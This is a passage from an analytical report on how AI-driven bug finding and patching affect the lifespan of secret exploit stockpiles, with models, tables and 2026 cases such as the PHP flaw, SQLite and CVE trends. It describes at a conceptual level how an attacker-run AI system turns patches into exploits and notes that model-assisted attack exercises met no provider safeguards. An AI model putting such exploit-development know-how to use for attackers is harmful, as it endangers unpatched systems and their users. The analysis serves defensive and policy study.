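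Public patches could prolong the usefulness of a secret exploit that is chained with another. At BUSBY's average loss rate, a chain of two exploits lasts about three and a half years. If the holder could always replace one of them with an exploit built from the latest public fixes, the chain would last as long as the other exploit, 6.9 years on average, with some interruptions.

Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that keeping the best closed models away from attackers delays all this by only six to seven months. Epoch AI's researchers described their task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

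### Attackers who read patches

In November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attackers' system that turns patches into exploits without human help. As of their previous edition, in September, Google's analysts had seen no fully automatic attack system in use. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system, called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. The analysts found it on a server its operator had left exposed.

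The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into real systems. But it also held password-guessing scripts, which could account for some of the break-ins. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the settings calls the system a pilot. These findings are good evidence that attackers have automated the whole process, but much weaker evidence that they do it on a large scale.

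Google expects n-days to suit attackers' AI models better than zero-days do. A patch narrows the search to a small amount of code, while someone looking for a zero-day may search an entire program and find nothing.

The case of PaperCut, whose software manages office printers, shows how a secret exploit can become widely available. In late August 2026, attackers were chaining two zero-day flaws in PaperCut servers. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that models had helped to write. At one organisation, Riley says, the intruders had control of the whole network within minutes. If a different group ran this campaign, as seems likely, the first attackers had lost their exclusive use of the chain, while the number of victims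 rose.

Many of the exploits that circulate after a patch are worthless. Markovic mentions a flood of AI-written ones that don't work. Counting the exploits published after a patch would therefore greatly overstate how much it adds to attackers' stocks. Lbath and colleagues see no noticeable change so far in the publicly recorded time from disclosure to attack.

Sometimes attackers may not even need the patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, relays Madhavapeddy's account of what happened after developers shared a security patch for discussion. Such a patch normally takes a few days to handle and is released within a week or two, but attempts to exploit that type of flaw reached his website within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy then tried to find the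 flaw himself. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his own agents found it when he knew only roughly what it was about, and that he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

This is one maintainer's experience, and he knows the code far better than most attackers would. Websites also receive crude probes all day, so the ten minutes could be partly coincidence. The result is still plausible, because GLM-5.3 could pick security fixes out of Mozilla's code without any hint about which they were.

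If it holds more widely, it undermines the embargo, the period in which the finder of a flaw and the maintainers keep quiet until a fix is ready. Lbath and colleagues point out that the usual 90-day embargo is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. The holder of a secret exploit would also lose exclusivity earlier, before a patch had protected any target.

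### How long machines stay unpatched

Browsers are close to the best case for fast patching. Firefox downloads updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts it, and both Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those computers received the update.

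Other organisations are much slower. A patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, quote a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the rest will have software that updates itself, so the share that installs updates within two weeks is probably higher. Murphy and Stone argue that many badly protected firms have escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all, and that cheap AI labour will end this protection.

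Industrial control systems and medical devices take even longer to patch. Their owners may be able to install updates only during fixed maintenance periods, or may depend on the manufacturer for them. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, advises owners to protect such devices by other means where patching isn't feasible. Some products, such as those targeted by BUSBY's "immortal" exploits, never get a patch because their maker has abandoned them.

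Faster exploit writing therefore helps attackers in different ways, depending on how quickly the target installs patches. If AI cuts the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit from 30 days to one, an attacker who used to be too late against software whose users all have the fix after 19 days now has 18 days to use the exploit. Against a company that takes 180 days to patch, the attacker's time grows from 150 days to 179, a gain of about a fifth. Against a machine that goes two years without an update, the gain is only 4%. In that case, AI mainly changes how many patches attackers have the resources to exploit and how many attackers can do it.

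### The same patch on a phone and in a factory

Suppose a phone and a plant controller (the computer that runs valves and motors in a factory) contain the same networking library. An agency knows of a flaw in the library and has a working exploit for each device. The library's maintainers then find the flaw and release a patch.

The makers of the two devices still have to include that patch in their own updates. Tierney and colleagues found that updates come every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. If the intervals are regular, the average wait for the next update is 10 days for the phone and 89 for the controller. Assume that half of the remaining phones then install the update each week, that factories install theirs at a maintenance shutdown every two years, and that makers no longer support a tenth of the controllers.

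| Time since the library's patch | Phones still vulnerable | Controllers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 100% |
| 38 days | 6% | 100% |
| 1 year | 0% | 66% |
| 2 years | 0% | 21% |
| 5 years | 0% | 10% |

A phone stays vulnerable for about 20 days on average, and a supported controller for about 15 months. The phone exploit is nearly useless to the agency by the second month, but the agency can keep using the controller exploit for years, against fewer and fewer factories.

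A rival that didn't know about the flaw can now study the patch too. It gains very little against phones unless it works within days, but it has more than a year to attack controllers, if it can build the exploit at all. AI may be much less help with controllers. The tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI covered browsers and Windows, and the system discovered by Google attacked web applications. A controller runs on unusual hardware that an attacker may have to buy for testing, and it often sits deep inside a factory's network.

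### The secret stock and the common stock

Most of the bugs AI finds are probably not in anyone's arsenal, but attackers can still study the patches for them. A faulty patch is worse because it can reveal the flaw without fixing it.

Suppose that AI helps maintainers patch 1,000 serious flaws a year, and that an agency held exploits for five of them. The agency loses five zero-days. Suppose also that attackers turn one patch in ten into a working exploit. That rate is well below the 16 out of 39 that Mythos achieved in Anthropic's two tests, but those tests used software that suited the model. The attackers' work would then add 100 exploits a year to the n-days available to anyone with a model and a little money.

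The common stock settles at the number of exploits added each year multiplied by their average life in years. If all 100 exploits added each year were for phones like those in the example, only five or six would be usable at any one time, compared with about 124 if they were all for supported controllers. Doubling the number of patches would double both figures unless machines also received the patches sooner.

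AI patching can therefore shrink one state's secret stock of exploits while giving everybody else more n-days to use. The state loses most when its targets update quickly, and it tends to have paid the most for exploits against those targets. Slow updates help attackers without their own researchers the most.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. This should help Firefox users, who are at risk mainly in the days before a release, but it would do little for a factory that can't install the fix until its next shutdown in eighteen months.

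## Are exploitable bugs scarce enough for AI to strip an arsenal?

In the example of the 1,000 patched flaws, an agency held exploits for five of them. Only the agencies know the real overlap, and it depends largely on how many exploitable bugs there are. If there are few, people searching the same program will often find the same ones, and defenders who keep fixing them will eventually run out of bugs to fix. If there are very many, defenders can fix thousands a year and still miss most of the bugs in a secret stock.

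### Overlap and exhaustion

Let *B* be the number of bugs in some set of programs that a capable searcher could find and exploit, and let *D* be the number that defenders find and fix in a year. If defenders pick their bugs at random, they fix any given bug with a chance of *D/B*, so a holder of secret exploits should expect to lose that share of its stock. With 100 fixes a year, the figures are as follows:

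| Findable bugs | Share of the stock lost to these fixes each year | Mean life of an exploit | Years until no bugs are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.0 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6.4 years | 100 |

The mean lives are the result of adding these losses to BUSBY's hazard rate of 0.145 a year, assuming the 100 fixes come on top of the ordinary ones. The last column assumes that no new bugs appear. With 1,000 bugs at the start, the share lost each year rises, because after five years only 500 are left and the next 100 fixes remove a fifth of them.

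Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for bugs. If two teams search a program separately, we can estimate *B* by multiplying the number of bugs one team found by the number the other found, then dividing by the number both found.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offers a rare check on this, because the organisers planted the bugs and knew there were 63. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 and the finalists' systems found 54, with 32 in common. These counts give an estimate of 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57 bugs. That is too low because both kinds of search tended to catch the easier bugs, and both missed seven. In real software, where nobody has chosen the bugs for a contest, the estimate could fall much further short. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that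 search popular open-source projects for bugs, so comparing their findings would at least give a lower bound on the number of bugs in those projects.

*B* also depends on who is searching. A better model can find and exploit bugs that an older one couldn't, so it raises *B* for everyone who has it and *D* for the defenders.

### Searches are not random

Many defenders and attackers now use the same few models, which may lead them to the same bugs. But an arsenal's owner may also have exploits for bugs that its own experts found and that models tend to miss.

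Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 bugs come easily to current models, and that 80 of the defenders' 100 fixes are among those 500. Defenders then fix 16% of the easy bugs each year and about 0.2% of the others. A holder's losses depend on how it built its stock:

| How the holder chose its exploits | Share that are for easy bugs | Share of the stock lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Found most of them with similar models | 80% | 12.8% |
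| Picked bugs at random | 5% | 1.0% |
| Kept only bugs that models miss | 0% | 0.2% |

The arsenal holder that relies on AI models to find bugs loses more than 10% of its exploits a year, even though bugs are plentiful. An arsenal built quickly with AI may therefore lose its exploits quickly too, while exploits that experts found by hand could last almost as long as before.

There is little evidence on how often models find the same bugs. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of an old safety technique, in which several separately written versions of a program run side by side so that a mistake in one does not affect the others. Three versions written by language models gave only 43% of the benefit expected from fully independent versions, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. They may also overlook the same mistakes in other people's code, but the benchmark did not test that.

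On the other hand, two runs of the same model can find different things, as Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD did. If two people had each run the model once on that code, they probably would not both have found the 27-year-old flaw.

A holder can also test its own stock by privately running an open-weight model over the software it targets and seeing which of its secret bugs the model reports. This only protects it against models it already has. A holder that had checked its Firefox exploits against Claude Opus 4.6 would have learned very little about which ones Mythos would expose, since Mythos found more than ten times as many bugs in Firefox.

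### A dispute from before AI

Security researchers were arguing about the size of *B* long before language models could analyze code. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, looked for signs that mature software was running out of bugs and found no clear depletion. He therefore doubted that searching for bugs was worth the effort. If fixing a bug doesn't noticeably reduce the number left, publishing the fix may mainly expose everyone who hasn't installed it.

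A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, whose developers audit its code unusually carefully. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been in the code since before the study began. People reported these old vulnerabilities less often over time, but the decline was slow, and half of them lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

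Mythos found its 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, along with several dozen other findings. That flaw was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter studied it. The decline they measured was real, but at least part of it must have come from auditors running out of bugs they could find with the methods of the time. A future decline in AI findings could mislead people in the same way.

In a 2014 speech at Black Hat, the security analyst Dan Geer proposed that the United States buy vulnerabilities at ten times any competing offer and make them all public. This would ruin other countries' arsenals only if bugs are scarce enough for one buyer to get most of them. Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Atlantic* that year that bugs seemed plentiful. If so, American and Chinese agencies would mostly hold different ones, and fixing those the Americans found would remove few from the Chinese stock. He added that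 some bugs are much easier to find than others, so agencies still sometimes find the same ones.

Schneier's qualification seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement, because bugs can be plentiful overall but scarce where everybody looks. Geer wanted to pay people to hand over bugs they had found, but with AI, defenders can now search a large program themselves for a few thousand dollars. If that raises fixes from 100 a year to 1,000, a pool of 10,000 bugs loses 10% a year instead of 1%, and a stock chosen at random from it loses bugs as fast as one in the sparse case.

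### Ten-year-old bugs

Old bugs are the best place to look for signs that bugs are running out, since nobody is adding to them. Lbath and colleagues dated as many bugs as they could by finding the software release that introduced each one. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of bugs that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high ran at 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate across several groups of software, including the Linux kernel, Windows and open-source packages.

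Most of this increase came from a rise in reports of bugs of all ages. Among bugs with a known date, the share that were old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most of the Linux kernel's bugs but only 2% to 3% of those in other software, so these figures may not hold for software in general.

Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the bugs are running out. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but it is too early for the numbers to show much else. When a new tool is first used on old code, reports of old bugs will jump whether there are 1,000 of them or 100,000. The difference appears later, when the reports either fall off or keep coming. Suppose a model could find 800 old bugs in a program, and the program's maker used it to find half of those remaining every six months. The reports would run at 400, 200, 100 and 50 per half-year, but the first four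 months of data would show only the initial surge.

The age of these bugs does matter for arsenals, because a bug that has survived ten years of audits and fuzzing resembles the long-lived part of BUSBY's stock, which outlasted everything defenders tried. Holders of good exploits could have ignored AI if it had found only shallow, recent bugs.

Some practitioners expect the surge in bug discoveries to end once defenders have searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues built a scenario for this from what happened after developers first introduced fuzzing and security audits. In the scenario, new findings halve every 10 to 24 months after the peak, so two years later they are at 19% to 50% of the peak level. This decline is an assumption, based on tools that improved much more slowly than language models. Others, including Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, doubt that fixing bugs one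 at a time will ever eliminate them.

In 2025, Stenberg found that most of the AI-written bug reports he received for his own project, curl, were invalid. By October 2026 he was receiving many good ones, so curl had not run out of bugs, but most of the bugs reported were of low or medium severity. Severe bugs may be running out in a small program as heavily checked as curl, even though minor ones still turn up.

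In Firefox, which is much larger, Mythos by contrast found 271 vulnerabilities after Mozilla had fixed the 22 from Opus 4.6. The earlier search had therefore removed only a small part of what a better model could find. Months after Mozilla fixed the 271, an open-weight model no better than Mythos still found an unpublished flaw while attacking the browser for Epoch AI. One flaw doesn't show that many more remain, and programmers may have introduced it in the meantime, but the 271 fixes had not made Firefox safe from an attacker with a few thousand dollars. Lbath and colleagues point out that counts of fixed bugs, such as Mozilla's, do not measure how many are left.

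### New code keeps adding bugs

Fixing bugs in old code can't empty the pool of findable bugs for good, because programmers keep adding new ones. If programmers add *N* findable bugs a year and defenders fix a share *f* of the pool each year, the pool settles at *N/f*, just as a stock of exploits settles at its inflow divided by its hazard rate. For example, if programmers add 100 bugs a year and defenders fix 10% of the pool, it settles at 1,000. If AI raises the share they fix to 50%, the pool shrinks to 200.

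Each year, defenders would find half of a randomly chosen stock of bugs, and the holder would have only 200 bugs from which to replace them. Most of the replacements would be recent bugs, so the holder would have to keep searching each new release of the software it targets.

AI also affects *N*, because it writes code as well as checking it. If programmers use it to produce twice as much code with as many flaws per line, *N* doubles, and with 50% of bugs fixed each year the pool settles at 400 instead of 200. It is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower the number of flaws per line. Some of the AI patches in 1Password's test added new flaws, but its cases were much harder than most everyday programming. The tendency of models to repeat the same mistakes could matter more. If a popular model tends to write unsafe code for handling file names, the same flaw could appear in thousands of unrelated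 programs. An attacker who noticed the pattern could build many exploits from it, but a defender could also use it to search for all of the copies.

Several things lower *N*. A software maker can run a model over each change and catch bugs before release, as happened with Big Sleep's first find in SQLite. Programmers can also write new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has set aside. In such a language, the false length in Tarn's file-transfer program would normally have caused an error instead of giving the attacker control. The share of Android vulnerabilities involving memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But logic bugs remain possible in any language, and most old code is still in C or similar languages. The largest C programs that models have translated into safe Rust so far are a few thousand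 lines long.

### Fixes that remove many bugs at once

*D/B* describes what happens when defenders fix bugs one at a time. Defenders can also delete code, which removes all the bugs in it, including any that nobody has found. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic used a language model on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and cut a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach without a password. If bugs were spread evenly through that code, the cut removed about a fifth of them, however many there were. A secret exploit for one of the deleted bugs would stop working even if no defender had suspected the bug was there.

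Changes to a program's design can do the same. Google rebuilt Chrome so that each website runs in a separate process, which limits what one site can steal from another. The change covered 94 known bugs from 2014 to 2018 that had let sites bypass the barriers between them. Over six months, reports of such bugs fell from nine to two.

These methods would threaten a careful holder more than bug hunting does, because the holder can't avoid them by keeping only the bugs that models miss. They are slow, since engineers have to check that nothing important depended on the code they removed. But if bugs turn out to be plentiful, these methods are probably the only way for defenders to eliminate a large share of a secret stockpile.

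### A bug that attackers already held

Google has described one case in which AI deprived attackers of an exploit they were preparing to use. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965, was in SQLite. A database query with more summary calculations, such as counts and totals, than there were columns available for them would corrupt the program's memory.

Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't identify the vulnerability, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The group passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Sandra Joyce (2025), who heads the group, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the same job would have had to read through two versions of the source code. Her remark suggests that the search involved comparing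 versions, much as attackers do after a patch.

SQLite's developers released a fix in late June 2025, and Google announced the discovery in mid-July. Google said that only attackers had known about the vulnerability and that it had stopped them before they could exploit it.

Outsiders can't check this account. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the traces. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, it is also unclear what information Google gave Big Sleep, or how Google concluded that an attack was coming. At the time, there were no SQLite flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. That fits Google's claim to have acted before any attack, but it proves little because the list is incomplete. Google has a legitimate reason to protect its sources,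 but it also sells security services and could benefit from the claim.

If the account is accurate, an arsenal lost an item before it was used. The case is almost no evidence about *B*, though, because the team had clues about roughly where to look and was not running Big Sleep in an open-ended search. They could have succeeded just as well in a program with a thousand other bugs. The case also suggests a separate danger for holders. Preparing an exploit for use, unlike keeping it on an analyst's disk, can leave traces, and traces that used to be too faint to identify a bug may now be enough.

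At least one case involved no published tip-off. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, says one of its researchers spent $25 on AI to build a working exploit chain for software that runs a third of the web. It then turned out that attackers had been exploiting one of the flaws in the chain two months earlier. The company credits much of the success to the researcher, who had to choose where to look and direct the model. This is closer to a true collision than the SQLite case, but one example can't give a rate, and people rarely report that no attacker had a bug they found.

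### One PHP flaw, three reports

In the summer of 2026, several teams found the same flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. When a request uses more memory than the server allows, PHP stops working on it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if this happened at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who caused this could take over the server without logging in.

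Calif's *php2shell*, a history by the security firm that first reported the 2026 flaw, begins with a similar PHP flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. Esser considered his exploit too dangerous to publish, and two companies that sold exploits then wrote private ones. A close relative of the 2026 flaw was therefore in commercial stocks about 22 years earlier. PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the 2026 flaw for two years before it became public, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

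AI's main contribution was to make the weakness exploitable in practice. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) describe the work at Wiz, a cloud security company that was the second to report the weakness. An exploit had to combine several flaws and adapt to how each target arranged its memory, which they consider close to the limit of what people could do unaided. With the latest models, they built exploits for several applications in hours and took over test servers running WordPress, Drupal and Joomla. This is a clear example of a better model enlarging *B*, because a bug that was of little use to most attackers in 2024 had become valuable by 2026.

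According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), Calif reported the flaw through Patch the Planet on 11 August, Wiz reported it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause, with further ways to attack it, on 18 September, 38 days after the first report. If two teams had each found the flaw at a random time in the previous ten years, the chance that they found it within 13 days of each other, as Calif and Wiz did, would have been about 0.7%. Coincidences attract attention, so this case can't show how often separate teams find the same bug. But the most likely explanation for the timing is that Calif and Wiz had both recently gained access to models capable of finding the flaw.

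The three finds may not have been fully independent, so it is safer to count them as two. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, writes that OpenAI made its report independently. But *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), citing the PHP Foundation, describes Calif as the discoverer and says that OpenAI and Wiz later verified the flaws. Calif was also working in OpenAI's programme.

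In a fourth case, the searchers needed little help. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, said that his team had heard from one of the researchers only that a PHP bug was coming. They found the same bugs that night with a frontier model. The rumour narrowed the search, as Google's traces did in the SQLite case, but the weakness they found had survived for more than a decade.

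The flaws became known before PHP released its patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit them starting on 17 October. On 20 October their CVE numbers leaked, and PHP moved its release forward by a day. Half an hour after PHP announced the change, Calif accidentally posted a video of the exploit. Chainguard shipped its own fixed version the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc defended this by pointing to attacks already under way, while the PHP Foundation said its team had found no working public exploit. Mass attacks began soon after the official patches appeared on 21 October.

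According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The first known exploitation attempts came more than two months after Calif's report, which is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. An attacker could have had an exploit for years and used it only on a few targets that never noticed. The attempts in October may have come from someone who found the flaw independently. They may also have come from a leak, since many hosting and security companies were by then helping to prepare defences.

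If someone had built an exploit for this flaw by hand in 2016 and someone else had built one with AI in July 2026, both would have lost exclusivity in October 2026, the first after ten years and the second after three months. Exploits found with the newest models may often be as short-lived as the second, because other people get the same models at about the same time.

The October release left some flaws unfixed, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that the patch removed all the other variants of the problem, including some that were probably still untracked. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run code. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix was incomplete. PHP doesn't appear to be running out of bugs. The new finds may also reflect many people suddenly searching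 the same part of the code, which BUSBY's researchers had seen happen after earlier disclosures.

### Linux stops keeping AI finds secret

To deal with such collisions, the Linux kernel developers now ask in their documentation that people treat any bug found with a language model as public, Lbath and colleagues report. Presumably they reason that if one person found the bug with a model, someone else could too, so keeping the report private would delay the fix without keeping the bug secret. Stenberg has proposed a narrower change for curl, which is to handle minor vulnerabilities in the open.

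The rule reflects the judgement of maintainers, who are well placed to see duplicate reports, but it does not measure how often collisions happen. PHP's experience partly supports that judgement. The patch came 71 days after Calif's report, well inside the usual 90-day limit, but the secret did not last. By contrast, when Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system in 2008, the researchers and companies involved kept the details private until 13 days after the patches came out.

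The rule hurts someone who holds an exploit for a Linux bug, because others learn of the bug sooner. With a private report, the holder might have had two more months as one of a handful of people who knew. With a public report, other attackers can start work the same day, and defenders can look for signs of the attack before there is a patch. For the great majority of bugs, for which nobody holds an exploit, the rule only gives attackers an earlier start.

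### What nobody can see

None of this evidence measures how many of the bugs AI finds are also in intelligence agencies' stocks. Google would not identify the attackers who had the SQLite bug, and there is no public sign that an agency held an exploit for the PHP flaw. Nor can a rate be calculated from the US government's report on the zero-days it disclosed in 2023, because the report omits how many the government kept.

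The evidence gap is widest for the systems that the best exploits target. Much of the public evidence on AI bug finding comes from open-source software, because outsiders can read the code and researchers can publish what they find. Agencies also want exploits for phones, for closed software such as Windows, and for the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet. Mythos has found flaws in phone firmware and closed operating systems, but Anthropic has not published a count for either that could be used to estimate *B*.

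The overlap in closed software could be smaller or larger than in open source. Closed code is harder for outsiders to search, so fewer of them are likely to find an agency's bugs. But the maker has the source code and can search all of it with a model the agency may not have. A phone maker that did this thoroughly could remove a large part of an agency's stock in a single update, and neither would have a reason to tell the public.

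Researchers could partly answer this question by testing a current model on old leaks. They could give it unpatched versions of the software targeted in the CIA's Vault 7 files or by the exploits that the Shadow Brokers published, and count how many of the leaked vulnerabilities it finds in an open-ended search. The count would probably be too high, because the model's training data would include a great deal about those leaks. A firm like BUSBY could reduce this bias by running the test on exploits that have never become public. The firm would learn how much of its stock was at risk, but publishing the details could help defenders find the rest.

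## Do the records of 2026 show faster turnover?

In 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed more than twice as many bugs as in 2025, and investigators caught more zero-days in use. But the public records don't show whether secret exploits now stop working sooner. The time makers take to fix bugs and the time attackers take to exploit them have mostly stayed the same.

The best evidence would be a second study like RAND's, with the birth and death dates of one holder's exploits before and after AI began finding bugs in large numbers. Nobody has published one. The records that do exist cover other parts of a vulnerability's life:

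- CVE records count disclosed bugs, whether or not anyone held an exploit for them.
- Counts of zero-days caught in use are counts of exploits that attackers have lost or soon will, since a maker who learns of an attack normally releases a patch. They leave out exploits that died unused, and without the size of the stock they can't give a turnover rate.
- The time from report to fix is how long an exploit survives after an outsider reports its bug.
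- The time from disclosure to attack mainly shows how fast attackers gain n-days, and very little about how fast they lose exploits.

### Twice as many bugs

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records from January to October 2026 in the public CVE list as it stood on 31 October, compared with 39,638 from the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. In late September, Greig (2026) still quoted a projection of 96,000 for the whole year in *Google*, a news report in The Record. At October's pace, the total would have passed that before the middle of November.

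Software makers account for much of the increase. The number of records they issue for their own products grew 2.8-fold, after growing no more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold. Microsoft's monthly update covered 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026, then a record, and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI bug finding so far. This is plausible because makers already had access to their own code, so something else must have changed.

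Some of the growth, however, comes from changes in record-keeping. Six issuers of CVE records produced two thirds of the growth, and one of them, VulnCheck, deliberately increased the number it issued in 2026. The numbers were also rising steeply before AI could have had much effect. Greig cites a 263% rise in yearly submissions to the US national vulnerability database between 2020 and 2025.

Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. These total 2,290 records in ten months, up from 268 in all of 2025. This count is a minimum, because most records don't list any tool and cloud companies often fix what AI finds without requesting a record. But for AI to account for the whole increase of about 50,000 records, the true number would have to be more than 20 times the recorded one. The timing makes AI the most likely cause of a large part of the increase,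 but how large a part is unknown.

The growth in the number of records is a poor basis for estimating how long secret exploits now last. If every secret exploit's risk of exposure had risen in proportion to the number of records, BUSBY's hazard rate of 0.145 a year would now be about 0.33, and the mean life of an exploit would have fallen from 6.9 years to about three. But the same rule would mean that exploit lives had already fallen by more than two thirds between 2020 and 2025, and nobody has published evidence of that. Many of the new records also concern software that few agencies would stock exploits for. Greig mentions the router maker Totolink as one of the largest sources.

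AI seems to find bugs of a kind that attackers want. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google thinks AI found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI finds as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. Only about 3% of each group was rated above medium, so nearly all of that difference is between low and medium risk. Google attributes the difference largely to where researchers point their agents, and Lbath and colleagues found no difference in severity when they compared AI finds with other records from the same issuers.

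### More zero-days caught in use

Google counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days for 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They saw the annual count settling between 60 and 100.

In 2026 the numbers rose above that range. Markovic gives Google's average as 11 zero-days a month from January to August, up from 8 a month in 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 130. At the 2025 rate, eight months would have produced about 60, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 15 or so. Google's average implies about 88. A single exploit chain can contribute three or more zero-days, so they are not independent events, but the increase is still the best public sign that attackers used up more zero-days in 2026.

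Google attributes the growth in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted by Greig. It counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, including both zero-days and n-days, or 10.6 and 17.6 a month. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. N-days grew much faster in proportion, but about three of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month were zero-days. This split is approximate because the monthly averages are rounded.

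The count of zero-days may rise because attackers hold more of them, because attackers use them more freely now that they are easier to replace, or because defenders catch more. Charrier and colleagues say that researchers recovered more complete exploit chains in 2025 than before, which raises the count even if attackers behave the same way. They also think that attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits, and that their count for routers, firewalls and similar devices is too low because few of these run detection software.

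The records also give a rough idea of how often AI finds a bug that attackers are already using. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI against VulnCheck's list of exploited ones. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Garrity traced 126 published records to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had exploited one of those vulnerabilities.

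At least one of the 14 was a new n-day for attackers rather than a collision. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. The share of AI finds that attackers were visibly using before disclosure is therefore below 1.3%. That fits the view that exploitable bugs are plentiful, though it leaves out unused and undetected exploits. The figure is also early. CyberScoop notes that Project Glasswing started in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-hunting systems in May, so attackers had little time to exploit most of these finds before the end of June.

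### Fixes take as long as before

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys vulnerabilities from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the initiative's 14,738 advisories, spread evenly over time. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the series mainly shows whether the flood of AI-found bugs has slowed the repair of other bugs. It showed no such slowdown until the latest quarter, when the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the 120-day deadline. But that quarter covers only six weeks and 28 cases, and the median also rises when a maker clears a backlog of old reports. The deadline probably helps keep the series flat, because a maker that could fix a bug in two weeks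 has little reason to hurry when it has 120 days.

Chrome's median time to fix outside reports has fallen a little, from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days to fix. These reports may include better evidence or concern more urgent bugs. They are also mostly recent, and the figures cover only fixed bugs, so they leave out recent reports that are taking longer to fix.

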